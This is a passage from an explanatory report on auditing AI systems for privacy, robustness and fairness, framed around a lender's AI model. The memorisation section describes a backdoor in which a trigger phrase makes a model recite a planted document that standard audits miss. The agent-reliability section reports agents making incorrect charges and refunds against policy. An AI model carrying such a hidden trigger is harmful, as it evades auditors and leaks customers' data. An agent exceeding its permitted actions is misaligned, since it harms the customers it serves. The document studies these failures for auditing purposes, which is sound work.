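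The researchers then planted three errors in the training code while still claiming ε = 8:

| Training code | True ε | Steinke's bound | Mahloujifar's bound | Agrawal's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Records drawn twice as often as planned | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

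An audit detects an error only if its bound exceeds 8. The new method caught all three errors, Mahloujifar's caught two, and Steinke's caught none. A lender that relied on Steinke's method would have found no problem with a true ε of 22, which permits a factor of about 3.6 billion instead of 3,000. The new method's extra power depends on the totals following bell curves, which the researchers checked for this kind of training. The method also requires access that an outside attacker wouldn't have. Audits with access to only the finished model are usually weaker.

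Some published bounds have also been too high. An auditor guesses that a canary was in the training data if its score passes a chosen threshold. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) identifies audits that tried many thresholds on one set of scores and kept the one that gave the highest bound, without correcting for that selection. This is the same mistake as testing 20 models and reporting only the one that passes. For one audit of finished models, the best valid bound was 74 percent lower than the original method's when the proved ε was 1, and 12 percent lower when the proved ε was 10.

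### Finding errors in the code

A proof about an algorithm doesn't cover mistakes in the program that implements it. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, February 2026) reports an audit of 12 open-source privacy libraries that found 13 violations.

Their method, record-and-replay, tests whether private data influence a program's results only through a few functions that add noise. Everything else in the program should depend only on what those functions return. The tester first runs the program on a small dataset and records each noise function's inputs, settings and output, along with the state of the random-number generator. The tester then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, but makes each noise function return its recorded output and restores the generator's state. Everything outside the noise functions should be identical in both runs. If a setting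 or a branch of the program differs, private data have affected it without passing through the noise functions.

The tester also compares the inputs to each noise function in the two runs. If a function declares a sensitivity of 1 but its inputs differ by 2, it adds too little noise. Neither check requires statistics, so a developer can run both like any other software test. Freezing the randomness turns part of a probabilistic constraint into an exact invariant that one pair of runs can disprove. Developers who don't trust a noise function still have to run it many times to estimate its privacy loss, but they can do this without rerunning the whole program.

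Most of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes. SmartNoise, for example, capped extreme values in a dataset but then calculated its result from the uncapped original. A formula in Synthcity could set the noise to zero. MOSTLY AI's software could use its privacy budget twice on the same column and count it once. Opacus, a library for private training, used the exact number of training records in its calculations. That number is private under the definition Opacus uses, in which neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one person, though it would be harmless if they differed by replacing one. At least one error was safe because it made SmartNoise's accounting too cautious.

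A test that finds no errors covers only the datasets and program branches that the tester tried. The researchers also stopped examining each implementation at its first error, so the libraries may contain more errors.

### Memorisation and extraction

A customer may care more about whether the assistant could recite her record than whether an attacker can detect it. In August 2026, Che and colleagues showed that common tests of memorisation can give the wrong answer about whether a model could recite a record. They define memorisation as how much including a record in training raises the model's score on it, such as the probability it gives to the text. Extraction means getting the model to reveal a secret the attacker doesn't already know. They built models that have either one without the other.

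A model can memorise a secret that nobody can extract. Suppose a secret is 16 tokens long, and after training the model splits its probability at each position equally among four tokens, one of them correct. The true text is now far more probable than it was before training, so a memorisation test flags it. But about 4.3 billion other texts are just as probable, so an attacker can't tell which one is real.

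A model can also reveal a secret that memorisation tests miss. On the secret document's text, it might behave exactly like a copy that never trained on the document, so tests that score that text would detect nothing. But it would recite the document after a special trigger phrase. Building the complete version of this attack requires control over the training run, which a dishonest fine-tuning company would have. In experiments on language models with more than a billion parameters, one prompt recovered a planted text word for word, although standard audits had found no problem.

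Differential privacy limits extraction through any prompt, including a trigger, but the limit depends on how easy the secret is to guess. If someone without access to the model would guess it with probability κ, access raises that probability to at most e^ε × κ + δ. For one guess at a random four-digit PIN, κ is 1 in 10,000. With a negligible δ, the limit is 0.03 percent at ε = 1, 1.5 percent at ε = 5 and 30 percent at ε = 8. For a random ten-digit account number, the limit at ε = 8 is about 1 in 3 million. Auditors use long random canaries because recovering an easily guessed secret may be compatible with the claimed ε.

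In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured extraction under ordinary fine-tuning. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times, then prompted four small language models with the text that preceded each one. LLaMA-3.2-1B output 16 percent of the items that appeared five times, 64 percent of those that appeared ten times and 95 percent of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma-3-1B output almost none at ten repetitions but 62 percent at 50. Clipping without adding noise delayed extraction in some models, but it raised Gemma-3-1B's rate at 50 repetitions to 83 percent. A leading membership score predicted which items an attacker could extract barely better than chance.

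With private training at ε = 5, none of 9,600 attempts succeeded. The proof alone doesn't explain this result for the repeated items, because the guarantee covered each training example separately. For an item that appears 50 times, the simple bound gives ε = 250, which is too weak to give meaningful protection. The experiment shows that the noise stopped these attacks, but a stronger one might still succeed.

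### What privacy costs in accuracy

The same noise makes it harder for a model to learn. Noor and colleagues tested their models on judging whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Private training reduced LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy from 79 to 47 percent and Gemma-2-2B's from 87 to 74 percent. Clipping alone barely reduced accuracy, so the noise was responsible. Better settings might make the drop smaller, since the researchers used batches of only 64 examples to keep the comparison equal.

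Training privately from the start also reduces a model's performance. On a set of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 52 percent, compared with 71 for Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model without the guarantee. On trivia questions the scores were 11 and 40 percent. VaultGemma's overall results are close to those of GPT-2, and the paper *VaultGemma* estimates that private training is roughly five years behind ordinary training. However, Google found no memorised text when it tested the model on about a million samples of its training data, while every earlier Gemma model had memorised some.

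The lost accuracy can take the form of false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the originals. On science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4 percent of Gemma 3's were correct. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, although its training data were older than the articles. They also fine-tuned another model on new articles about AI. Without differential privacy, its accuracy on those topics rose from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. With differential privacy at ε = 8, its accuracy was 31.6 percent after fine-tuning, so it had apparently learned nothing useful about them.

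In principle, a private model can learn facts that appear in many records. But when Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, it learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even those that appeared 900 times. The experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency, but it suggests a practical problem for the lender. Noise that hides a phone number repeated 50 times may also prevent the model from learning a repayment rule that staff explained in 50 conversations.

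### What the definition leaves out

Differential privacy limits the effect of one person's data, so it gives little protection to a secret that many people share. Suppose 500 workers tell the assistant that their factory is about to close. Removing any one of them leaves 499 mentions, so the definition allows the model to learn and repeat the news. Smaller groups have partial protection. If four family members each mention the same illness, a guarantee of ε = 1 per person becomes ε = 4 for the family, and the permitted factor rises from 2.7 to 55. Auditors can measure this risk by planting repeated canaries, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

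The definition also permits inferences about people who were never in the data. The lender might learn from its model that customers who ask for a payment holiday and stop their pension contributions are often seriously ill. If a new customer does both, the lender can infer that she is probably ill. By the definition she has lost no privacy, because the model wasn't trained on her data. Supporters can reply that a rule against such inferences would forbid learning from data at all, and that nobody is worse off for having contributed. This is a good defence of the definition, but the customer cares about what the lender knows about her, however it found out. Protecting her requires a separate limit on what the lender may predict or do with its predictions.

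Whether a disclosure is harmful depends on who receives the information. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argues that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, which she calls contextual integrity. Differential privacy ignores these norms, so it protects a company's published phone number in the same way as a diagnosis. Suppose a customer tells the assistant that she is planning a divorce, and staff add this to the notes on an account she shares with her husband. If he later asks why a payment was late, the assistant could look up the notes and tell him. Even a model trained with ε = 0 could do this, because the information comes from the account, not from training. To prevent this, the lender needs access rules for the notes or a filter on the assistant's replies.

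## Robustness constraints: certificates and perturbation tests

A robustness constraint limits how much a system's behaviour may change when its inputs or working conditions change. A loan decision shouldn't change because an applicant rounds her income to the nearest hundred dollars, and an AI assistant shouldn't mishandle a request because the customer phrased it unusually.

### Local robustness and average accuracy

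A model f is locally robust at an input x if its answer stays the same throughout a perturbation set B(x), which contains every altered version of x that the constraint covers:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x)

If the system outputs a score, the constraint can allow the score to change by a small amount, such as 0.02. Individual fairness constraints have the same form, but they compare similar applicants instead of original and altered inputs.

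Average accuracy under shift, unlike local robustness, is the probability that the model answers correctly when inputs come from new conditions, such as a recession. Suppose the lender lists 100 small alterations of each application, and exactly one flips the decision. Choosing an alteration at random for each application then changes only about 1 percent of decisions, so average accuracy barely falls. But the model isn't locally robust at any application, and an applicant who can try all 100 alterations will always find the one that flips the decision.

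A model that approves everyone is locally robust everywhere, however inaccurate it is. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which its local robustness has been proved.

### Choosing the perturbation set

The choice of B(x) determines what the constraint means. Most research uses a set that is easy to handle mathematically. An L∞ set lets every input value change by up to ε. An L2 set, or ball, contains every input within a straight-line distance r of x, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

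These sets can leave out changes that matter. A standard image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Digital images usually store each value as one of 256 levels. Brightening the whole image by one level, which almost nobody would notice, moves it an L2 distance of √150,528/255 ≈ 1.52. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that researchers commonly certify L2 radii of 36/255 (about 0.14) or 1. A model could therefore hold a certificate at either radius and still change its answer when the image is brightened by one level.

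The lender has the same problem if it scales every input to between 0 and 1 and lets each move by up to 0.01. That set leaves out errors such as a clerk typing $45,000 instead of $54,000, or the software recording a blank field as zero. It also includes impossible applications. If the model receives income, monthly repayments and the ratio of repayments to income, the set includes applications where the ratio rises even though income rises and repayments fall. The model might then fail the test only on applications nobody could submit. The lender would do better to list the errors and manipulations it expects, and define a perturbation set for each.

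Realistic perturbation sets are harder to work with. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a camera moves slightly, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, while photographing objects indoors. The test allows each pixel any value in the range it takes during the movement, and the resulting box also contains images no camera could take. Another test uses a neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits and verifies the generator and the classifier together, so the proof covers only the slants the generator can produce.

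Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness. One set of tests in the competition uses small networks that screen messages to a chatbot, for example to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. The designers took each sentence, generated misspellings and rewordings that kept its meaning, and converted every version to a list of 30 numbers. They treated each list as a point in space and drew the smallest box containing all the points. The verifier had to prove that the network gives the right classification throughout the box. Many points in such a box may correspond to no sentence, and a wording that nobody generated can fall outside it. The lender could prove that its filter correctly classifies "Are you a robot?" and every point in the surrounding box, but the filter could still miss a customer who asks whether anybody real is there.

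### Attack tests

Once the lender has chosen a set, it can gather three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | If it succeeds | If it doesn't | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack test | An altered input violates the constraint | The constraint may or may not hold | Cannot prove robustness |
| Deterministic verification | The constraint holds over the whole set | The verifier finds a violation or runs out of time | Needs the model's weights and can be very slow |
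| Randomised smoothing | The answer is stable within a radius, with a small chance of error | The question remains open | Needs many runs per input and applies only to a modified model |

A common attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point in the perturbation set. It calculates which small change would most push the model towards a different answer, makes that change, and moves back to the nearest permitted point if it has left the set. It repeats these steps many times from each of many starting points. If the model's answer changes, the attack has found a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the model once.

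A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate, because a stronger one might succeed. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) notes that stronger attacks have broken many defences that had seemed effective. The 2026 competition included networks with counterexamples that their designers had hidden from standard attacks, to catch verifiers that treat a failure to find a counterexample as proof that none exists.

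SobolBox, one of the competing tools, samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it found. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, meaning they can be wrong. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 55 wrong or unsupported verdicts from SobolBox, the most of any tool that year. The count rose to 437 when they checked counterexamples with a tolerance of one millionth.

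### Deterministic verification

A verifier calculates limits on each neuron's output over the whole perturbation set, layer by layer, ending with the network's output. Simple intervals quickly become too wide. If a network subtracts a number between 0.4 and 0.6 from itself, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as unrelated and allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The leading verifiers express each neuron's limits as linear functions of the inputs, so that shared terms can cancel. If the limits are still too wide to decide whether the constraint holds, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases, such as one where a neuron is active and one where it is inactive, and recalculates the limits for each.

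Results from the annual competition show how far this approach has advanced. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others. It won again in 2026 on a larger set of problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, solving 94 percent of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second.

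Proving robustness takes far more sophisticated methods than disproving it. The 2026 competition included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs a standard attack and then makes a simple attempt at a proof. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs.

The 94 percent figure partly reflects which problems the organisers included. The competing teams vote on what goes into the main track, and many of its networks are small. Two vision transformers, image classifiers with the same basic design as most language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and their perturbation set lets each colour value change by only one level. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 problems, in some of which only a single pixel changes.

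Certified accuracy better shows what remains difficult. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be easy to certify on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0 percent when each colour value could change by up to two levels. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of eight levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Across six such networks, 5 percent of 60,000 attempts were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds.

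Verifiers also have bugs. In 2026 the organisers counted one wrong or unsupported verdict from the winner, 94 from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum. Rounding causes a subtler problem. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. Many verifiers prove properties for exact arithmetic, but the lender's computers round, so a proof that holds by only a tiny margin may not apply to the model as the lender runs it.

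### Networks with a built-in limit

An engineer can instead design a network to limit its sensitivity. If f can change by at most K times the distance between any two inputs, K is called a Lipschitz bound. Individual fairness can place the same kind of limit on a loan score.

If the decision depends on whether f is above or below zero, no change to x smaller than |f(x)|/K can flip it. For the lender, f could be the loan score minus the cut-off. If an applicant scores 0.08 above the cut-off and K is 0.5, no change smaller than 0.16 can reverse the approval. Calculating this bound requires only one run of the model.

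It is hard to find a small K because the bounds for successive layers multiply. If each of 32 layers has a bound of 1.1, the total is about 21, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt design keeps each layer's bound at 1 by using matrices that preserve the length of any vector they multiply. Earlier networks of this kind took a lot of computation to train at large sizes. LipNeXt's training method adjusts the matrices directly and made it practical to train networks with one and two billion parameters.

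On ImageNet, the larger network classified 57.0 percent of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2 percent at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 scored 41.0 and 22.4 percent, compared with 18.8 and 14.2 percent for an earlier design. These are advances, but the network trained for the larger radius still misclassifies most images. The method is also hard to apply to the lender's assistant, because the assistant uses attention, and nobody has a simple way to bound attention's sensitivity. LipNeXt replaces attention with an operation that shifts information between neighbouring parts of an image.

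### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's answers. In the version that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, it certifies an L2 radius as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ.
2. Add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input and run the model. Repeat this, say, 50 times, and take the most common answer.
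3. Repeat with a larger batch of fresh noise, and calculate a lower confidence limit p on the probability of that answer. Using the same draws to choose the answer and to estimate its probability would bias p upwards.
4. If p is greater than ½, certify the answer within the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, don't certify it.

Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 means that 90 percent of the area under the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64.

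The formula works because moving the input by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy inputs by r, and the old and new clouds overlap. For any model, the probability of the original answer cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, the probability is still at least 75 percent after a move of 0.3, and it cannot fall to 50 percent until the distance reaches 0.64. The formula is for two classes. It remains valid with more, but is conservative because it treats all the other answers as one class.

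The number of runs limits the radius. If 1,950 noisy runs all give the same answer, p is at least about 0.9965 with 99.9 percent confidence, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.35. Ten times as many runs would raise the radius only to about 1.7. More noise also allows a larger radius, but the model must then recognise noisier inputs.

Zargarbashi and colleagues smoothed a standard ImageNet classifier, using σ = 0.5 and 2,000 runs per image. Certified accuracy was 56.1 percent at a radius of 0.14, 47.6 percent at 0.5 and 41.1 percent at 0.75. The first figure is well above LipNeXt's 41.2 percent at almost the same radius, but LipNeXt needs only one run per image and its guarantee has no sampling error.

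The certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy inputs. If a lender instead deploys the original model, which scores each application once, the certificate doesn't apply to that model. This kind of noise suits incomes better than yes-or-no answers, such as whether an applicant owns a home.

### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

Two thousand runs for every input would be too slow for many systems. In November 2026 Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed running the full procedure on only a few hundred examples before deployment. They identify the examples that smoothing fails to certify, then choose a confidence threshold that the model rarely exceeds on noisy copies of those examples. After deployment, the system makes one noisy copy of each new input and approves the answer if the model's confidence on that copy is above the threshold.

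The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future inputs. In the main experiments, an attacker could change the model's answer and still get the changed answer approved for at most 5 percent of inputs on average. The number of runs fell from 2,000 for full smoothing to 51, of which 50 were for the majority vote. On ImageNet, the 51-run method had a certified accuracy of 48.5 percent at a radius of 0.14, compared with 56.1 percent for full smoothing. At a radius of 0.5, the figures were 28.0 and 47.6 percent, and at 0.75 the 51-run method certified nothing with the same classifier.

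The researchers also tested news article classification against an attacker who could insert tokens. The lower-compute method's certified accuracy was 66.3 percent for one inserted token and 4.5 percent for five. Full smoothing achieved 84.7 and 14.5 percent, and its certificate also covered other edits.

The 5 percent limit is an average, so the errors can all fall on one group. If self-employed people make up one in 20 of the lender's applicants, the guarantee would still hold even if the method wrongly approved the model's answer for every one of them. The guarantee also assumes that future inputs, before any tampering, resemble the examples used to set the threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as checking large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. In a test of the second use at a radius of 0.14, the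 average number of runs fell from 2,000 to 829 without reducing the share of images certified.

### Differences between training runs

Two models with almost identical accuracy can differ greatly in how often a verifier can certify their robustness. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. All reached about 99.5 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. Le and Cao tried to certify each network's robustness on the same 100 images.

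| Largest change to any input value | Average share certified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was between 5 and 12 points.

Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers, including *LipNeXt*, that report improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness without confidence intervals. They conclude that the improvements may be no larger than the variation between random seeds. The warning is reasonable, but the comparison is only approximate because Le and Cao used ordinary training, which did nothing to encourage robustness. Training that aims for robustness directly may give more consistent results. They also stopped training each network at a set accuracy, so some may have trained for longer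 than others.

The lender might respond by training ten models and keeping the most robust. Le and Cao tested whether a network that is robust on some images is also robust on others by splitting the 100 images into halves and comparing each network's results on the two. For the digits, the correlation was at least 0.97, so a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. For the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.31, though sampling error could explain much of this because each half had only 50 images.

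A certificate applies to one particular set of weights, so seed variance doesn't invalidate it. But, as with fairness results, the lender has to certify the model again after every retraining.

### Perturbation tests for agents

Nobody can yet calculate a certified radius for the lender's assistant when it holds a conversation, looks up accounts and issues refunds, but testers can make realistic changes and measure their effects. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using a framework based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They excluded the other 24 airline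 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

They ran every task five times under the same conditions, with random sampling turned off where the model allowed it. They then made three kinds of change:

- Another language model wrote five paraphrases of each instruction.
- Software injected faults, such as failed logins and tool errors, with a probability of 20 percent.
- The tools' interfaces changed, for example in the names of fields or the format of dates.

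For each kind of change, robustness is the agent's accuracy after the change divided by its original accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 72 percent scores 0.9, and so does one whose accuracy falls from 20 to 18 percent. Dividing by the original accuracy separates robustness from ability, but the ratio can hide gains and losses that cancel out. If paraphrasing makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, the agent still scores 1.

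One part of the consistency score measures whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)². With five runs, all successes or all failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. An agent that always completes the same 60 percent of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, whereas an agent with a 60 percent chance of success on every task would score 0.04 over unlimited runs. With only five runs, the second agent would average about 0.23 because chance often produces four or five matching results, so the test somewhat overstates the consistency of erratic agents. The other parts of the score measure how much the agent's actions and costs vary between runs.

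The overall reliability score averages robustness, consistency and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results). Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Most models handled faults and changed interfaces well, but their handling of paraphrases varied considerably. Outcomes remained inconsistent even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models did estimate their own chances of success more accurately and break fewer rules, although incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

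Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that agents will automatically become reliable as models improve. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect. An agent that always fails the same tasks is also easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, because the lender can send those tasks to staff.

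The study used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and another might give different results. τ-bench had 26 tasks, so a single task changes accuracy by almost 4 points. The scores for faults and changed interfaces may be high partly because those tests were too easy, covering only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. A lender whose databases change after release would need to repeat the tests or monitor the live system. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the findings may not hold for later ones.

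Five paraphrases are also a small sample of the ways a customer might phrase a request, and the researchers deliberately left out adversarial attacks.

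## Choosing limits, training to them and deciding on release

The lender can test precisely whether its approval gap stays within a 5-point limit without having a good reason for choosing 5. Laws, regulators and industry standards set some thresholds. Where they don't, the lender can base the limit on the harm a violation would cause, or require a new model to do at least as well as the one it replaces. Each approach requires someone to judge how much inequality is tolerable, because tests can't determine that.

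Two calculations can narrow the choice of limit. If 10,000 women apply each year, a 5-point gap means 500 fewer women get loans than would at the men's approval rate. A manager who wouldn't defend that number in public should choose a lower limit. But the amount of test data restricts how low it can be. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and approval rates near 50 percent, even an observed gap of zero has a 95 percent confidence interval that extends past 4 points, so a model could almost never pass a 3-point limit.

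### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical threshold comes from hiring guidelines that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. If an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, or disproportionate harm to that group. A lender that approves 42 percent of women and 50 percent of men has a ratio of 0.84, which passes the four-fifths test. The same lender would fail a test that limits the difference in approval rates to 5 percentage points, because its difference is 8.

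More data would not settle the disagreement. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the model clearly fails the 5-point limit but clearly passes the four-fifths rule, because the confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.805 to 0.877. The ratio also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. Approval rates of 90 and 80 percent easily pass the four-fifths rule, although the lender refuses the second group twice as often.

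The rule is only a rule of thumb, and it applies to jobs, not loans. The guidelines allow smaller differences to count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant. A low ratio also does not prove that an employer broke the law. Under disparate impact doctrine, a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group is unlawful unless the employer can justify it as a business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused to adopt an equally useful practice that did less harm.

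Federal support for that doctrine has weakened. In April 2025 a presidential executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not end private employment lawsuits, because Congress wrote disparate-impact liability for employment into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. The legal basis is weaker in lending, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't explicitly mention disparate impact. Liability there rested largely on a federal regulation, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing that liability from the regulation. A US lender would have to check the current regulation and the laws of each state where it lends before relying on any ratio.

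### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats credit assessment as a high-risk use of AI. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) explains that Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for possible bias, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither article specifies how large a gap between groups is too large, or which input changes a model must withstand.

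These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. If a credit-scoring system is on the market before the December 2027 deadline, the duties apply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

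The amendment also affects how the lender can measure bias. To compare ethnic groups, the lender needs to know its applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law puts in a specially protected category. Sex and age are not in that category. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

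The permission applies only where the processing is strictly necessary. According to Orrick, the lender must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would be enough. It must also pseudonymise the data, control who can see them, limit onward sharing and delete them promptly. The amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, and applicants can still decline to give their ethnicity. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for public equality bodies, lists data gaps and "ambiguity in thresholds" among its open challenges.

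### What the draft standards leave open

Technical standards could supply the missing numbers. The European Commission has asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for the standards to cover, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company then no longer has to justify a method of its own.

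The draft standard on risk management, available through iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A draft on bias followed in November 2026. Its abstract, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from DIN, Germany's standards institute, contains no numerical limit. It covers bias that providers and deployers do not want "according to their specification", which suggests that each company's own specification will set the limit. Work on accuracy is less advanced, since DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the start of that project to 4 August 2026.

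A standard without numbers can still improve practice, because the lender would have to write down its criteria and the evidence for them. But two lenders could follow the same procedure, choose limits of 3 and 15 points, and both claim to comply. Applicants could then infer little from the presumption about how equally either lender treats them.

### Who should choose the number

In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) argue that standards should define ways to measure fairness, so that results are comparable, but should not choose between the measures or set thresholds. A fairness threshold would specify how much discrimination is acceptable, which they consider a question for regulators and judges, unlike how much fire a material must resist, which a product standard can specify. Standards bodies are private associations in which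 industry has the most influence, and neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. A company could also use an official threshold to declare its system "fair enough" and stop improving it.

For *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed members of the committee responsible for the AI Act standards and found that the Act's emphasis on fundamental rights confused many technical specialists. Gornet concludes that standards bodies avoid hard value choices by keeping their texts general, and so risk repeating the principles they were supposed to make concrete. Davis and Schmidt describe the dilemma behind this avoidance. A committee can either decide the contested questions itself, which it arguably has no authority to do, or seek agreement among groups whose interests may be irreconcilable.

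Defenders of the system can point to public oversight and the participation of outside groups. The Commission requests each standard, can send a draft back, and can write its own "common specifications" if the standards neglect fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation contributed to the drafts on risk management and bias. This answers only part of the objection, because groups can take part without having much influence. Gornet found that large companies send teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money to participate.

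*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) offers a better reply. General standards would define test methods and the evidence a company must keep, and a separate profile for each sector would set the thresholds. For example, a medical triage profile could require a minimum rate of correctly detected illness and reliable confidence estimates for each demographic group. A railway profile could use the same tests with different limits. Gornet similarly proposes standards for specific uses.

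This division doesn't settle who writes the lending profile, but a financial regulator would have more expertise and public authority than a general AI committee. Leaving the question to judges doesn't help the lender decide whether to release a model, because a court usually rules after someone has complained of harm. Until a sector threshold exists, the lender has to choose its own limit, and it has even less public authority than a standards body. It should at least do so before it sees the model's results, and publish its reasons.

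### Why a penalty is not enough

Once the lender has a limit, it can build the limit into training. One way is to add a penalty for the approval gap to the training objective, but then an engineer has to guess the penalty's weight. If the weight is too small, the gap stays above 5 points, and if it is too large, the model loses accuracy to make the gap smaller than the lender required. Constrained training often uses a penalty too, but the software adjusts the weight, so the engineer has to choose only the limit. The software raises the weight while the gap exceeds the limit and lowers it when the gap is well below the limit.

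Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, show that a penalty in an algorithm's objective can fail to prevent the harm it penalises. They simulated a person with type 1 diabetes and let an algorithm adjust the insulin doses before meals. Its objective penalised episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, but it often proposed treatments that made them more common.

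Any training algorithm has to estimate harm from limited data, and a treatment can look safe in that data by luck. A constraint applied during training has the same weakness, since a model can keep the gap at 5 points among past applicants but exceed 5 points among new ones. The lender therefore needs a separate test on data not used in training.

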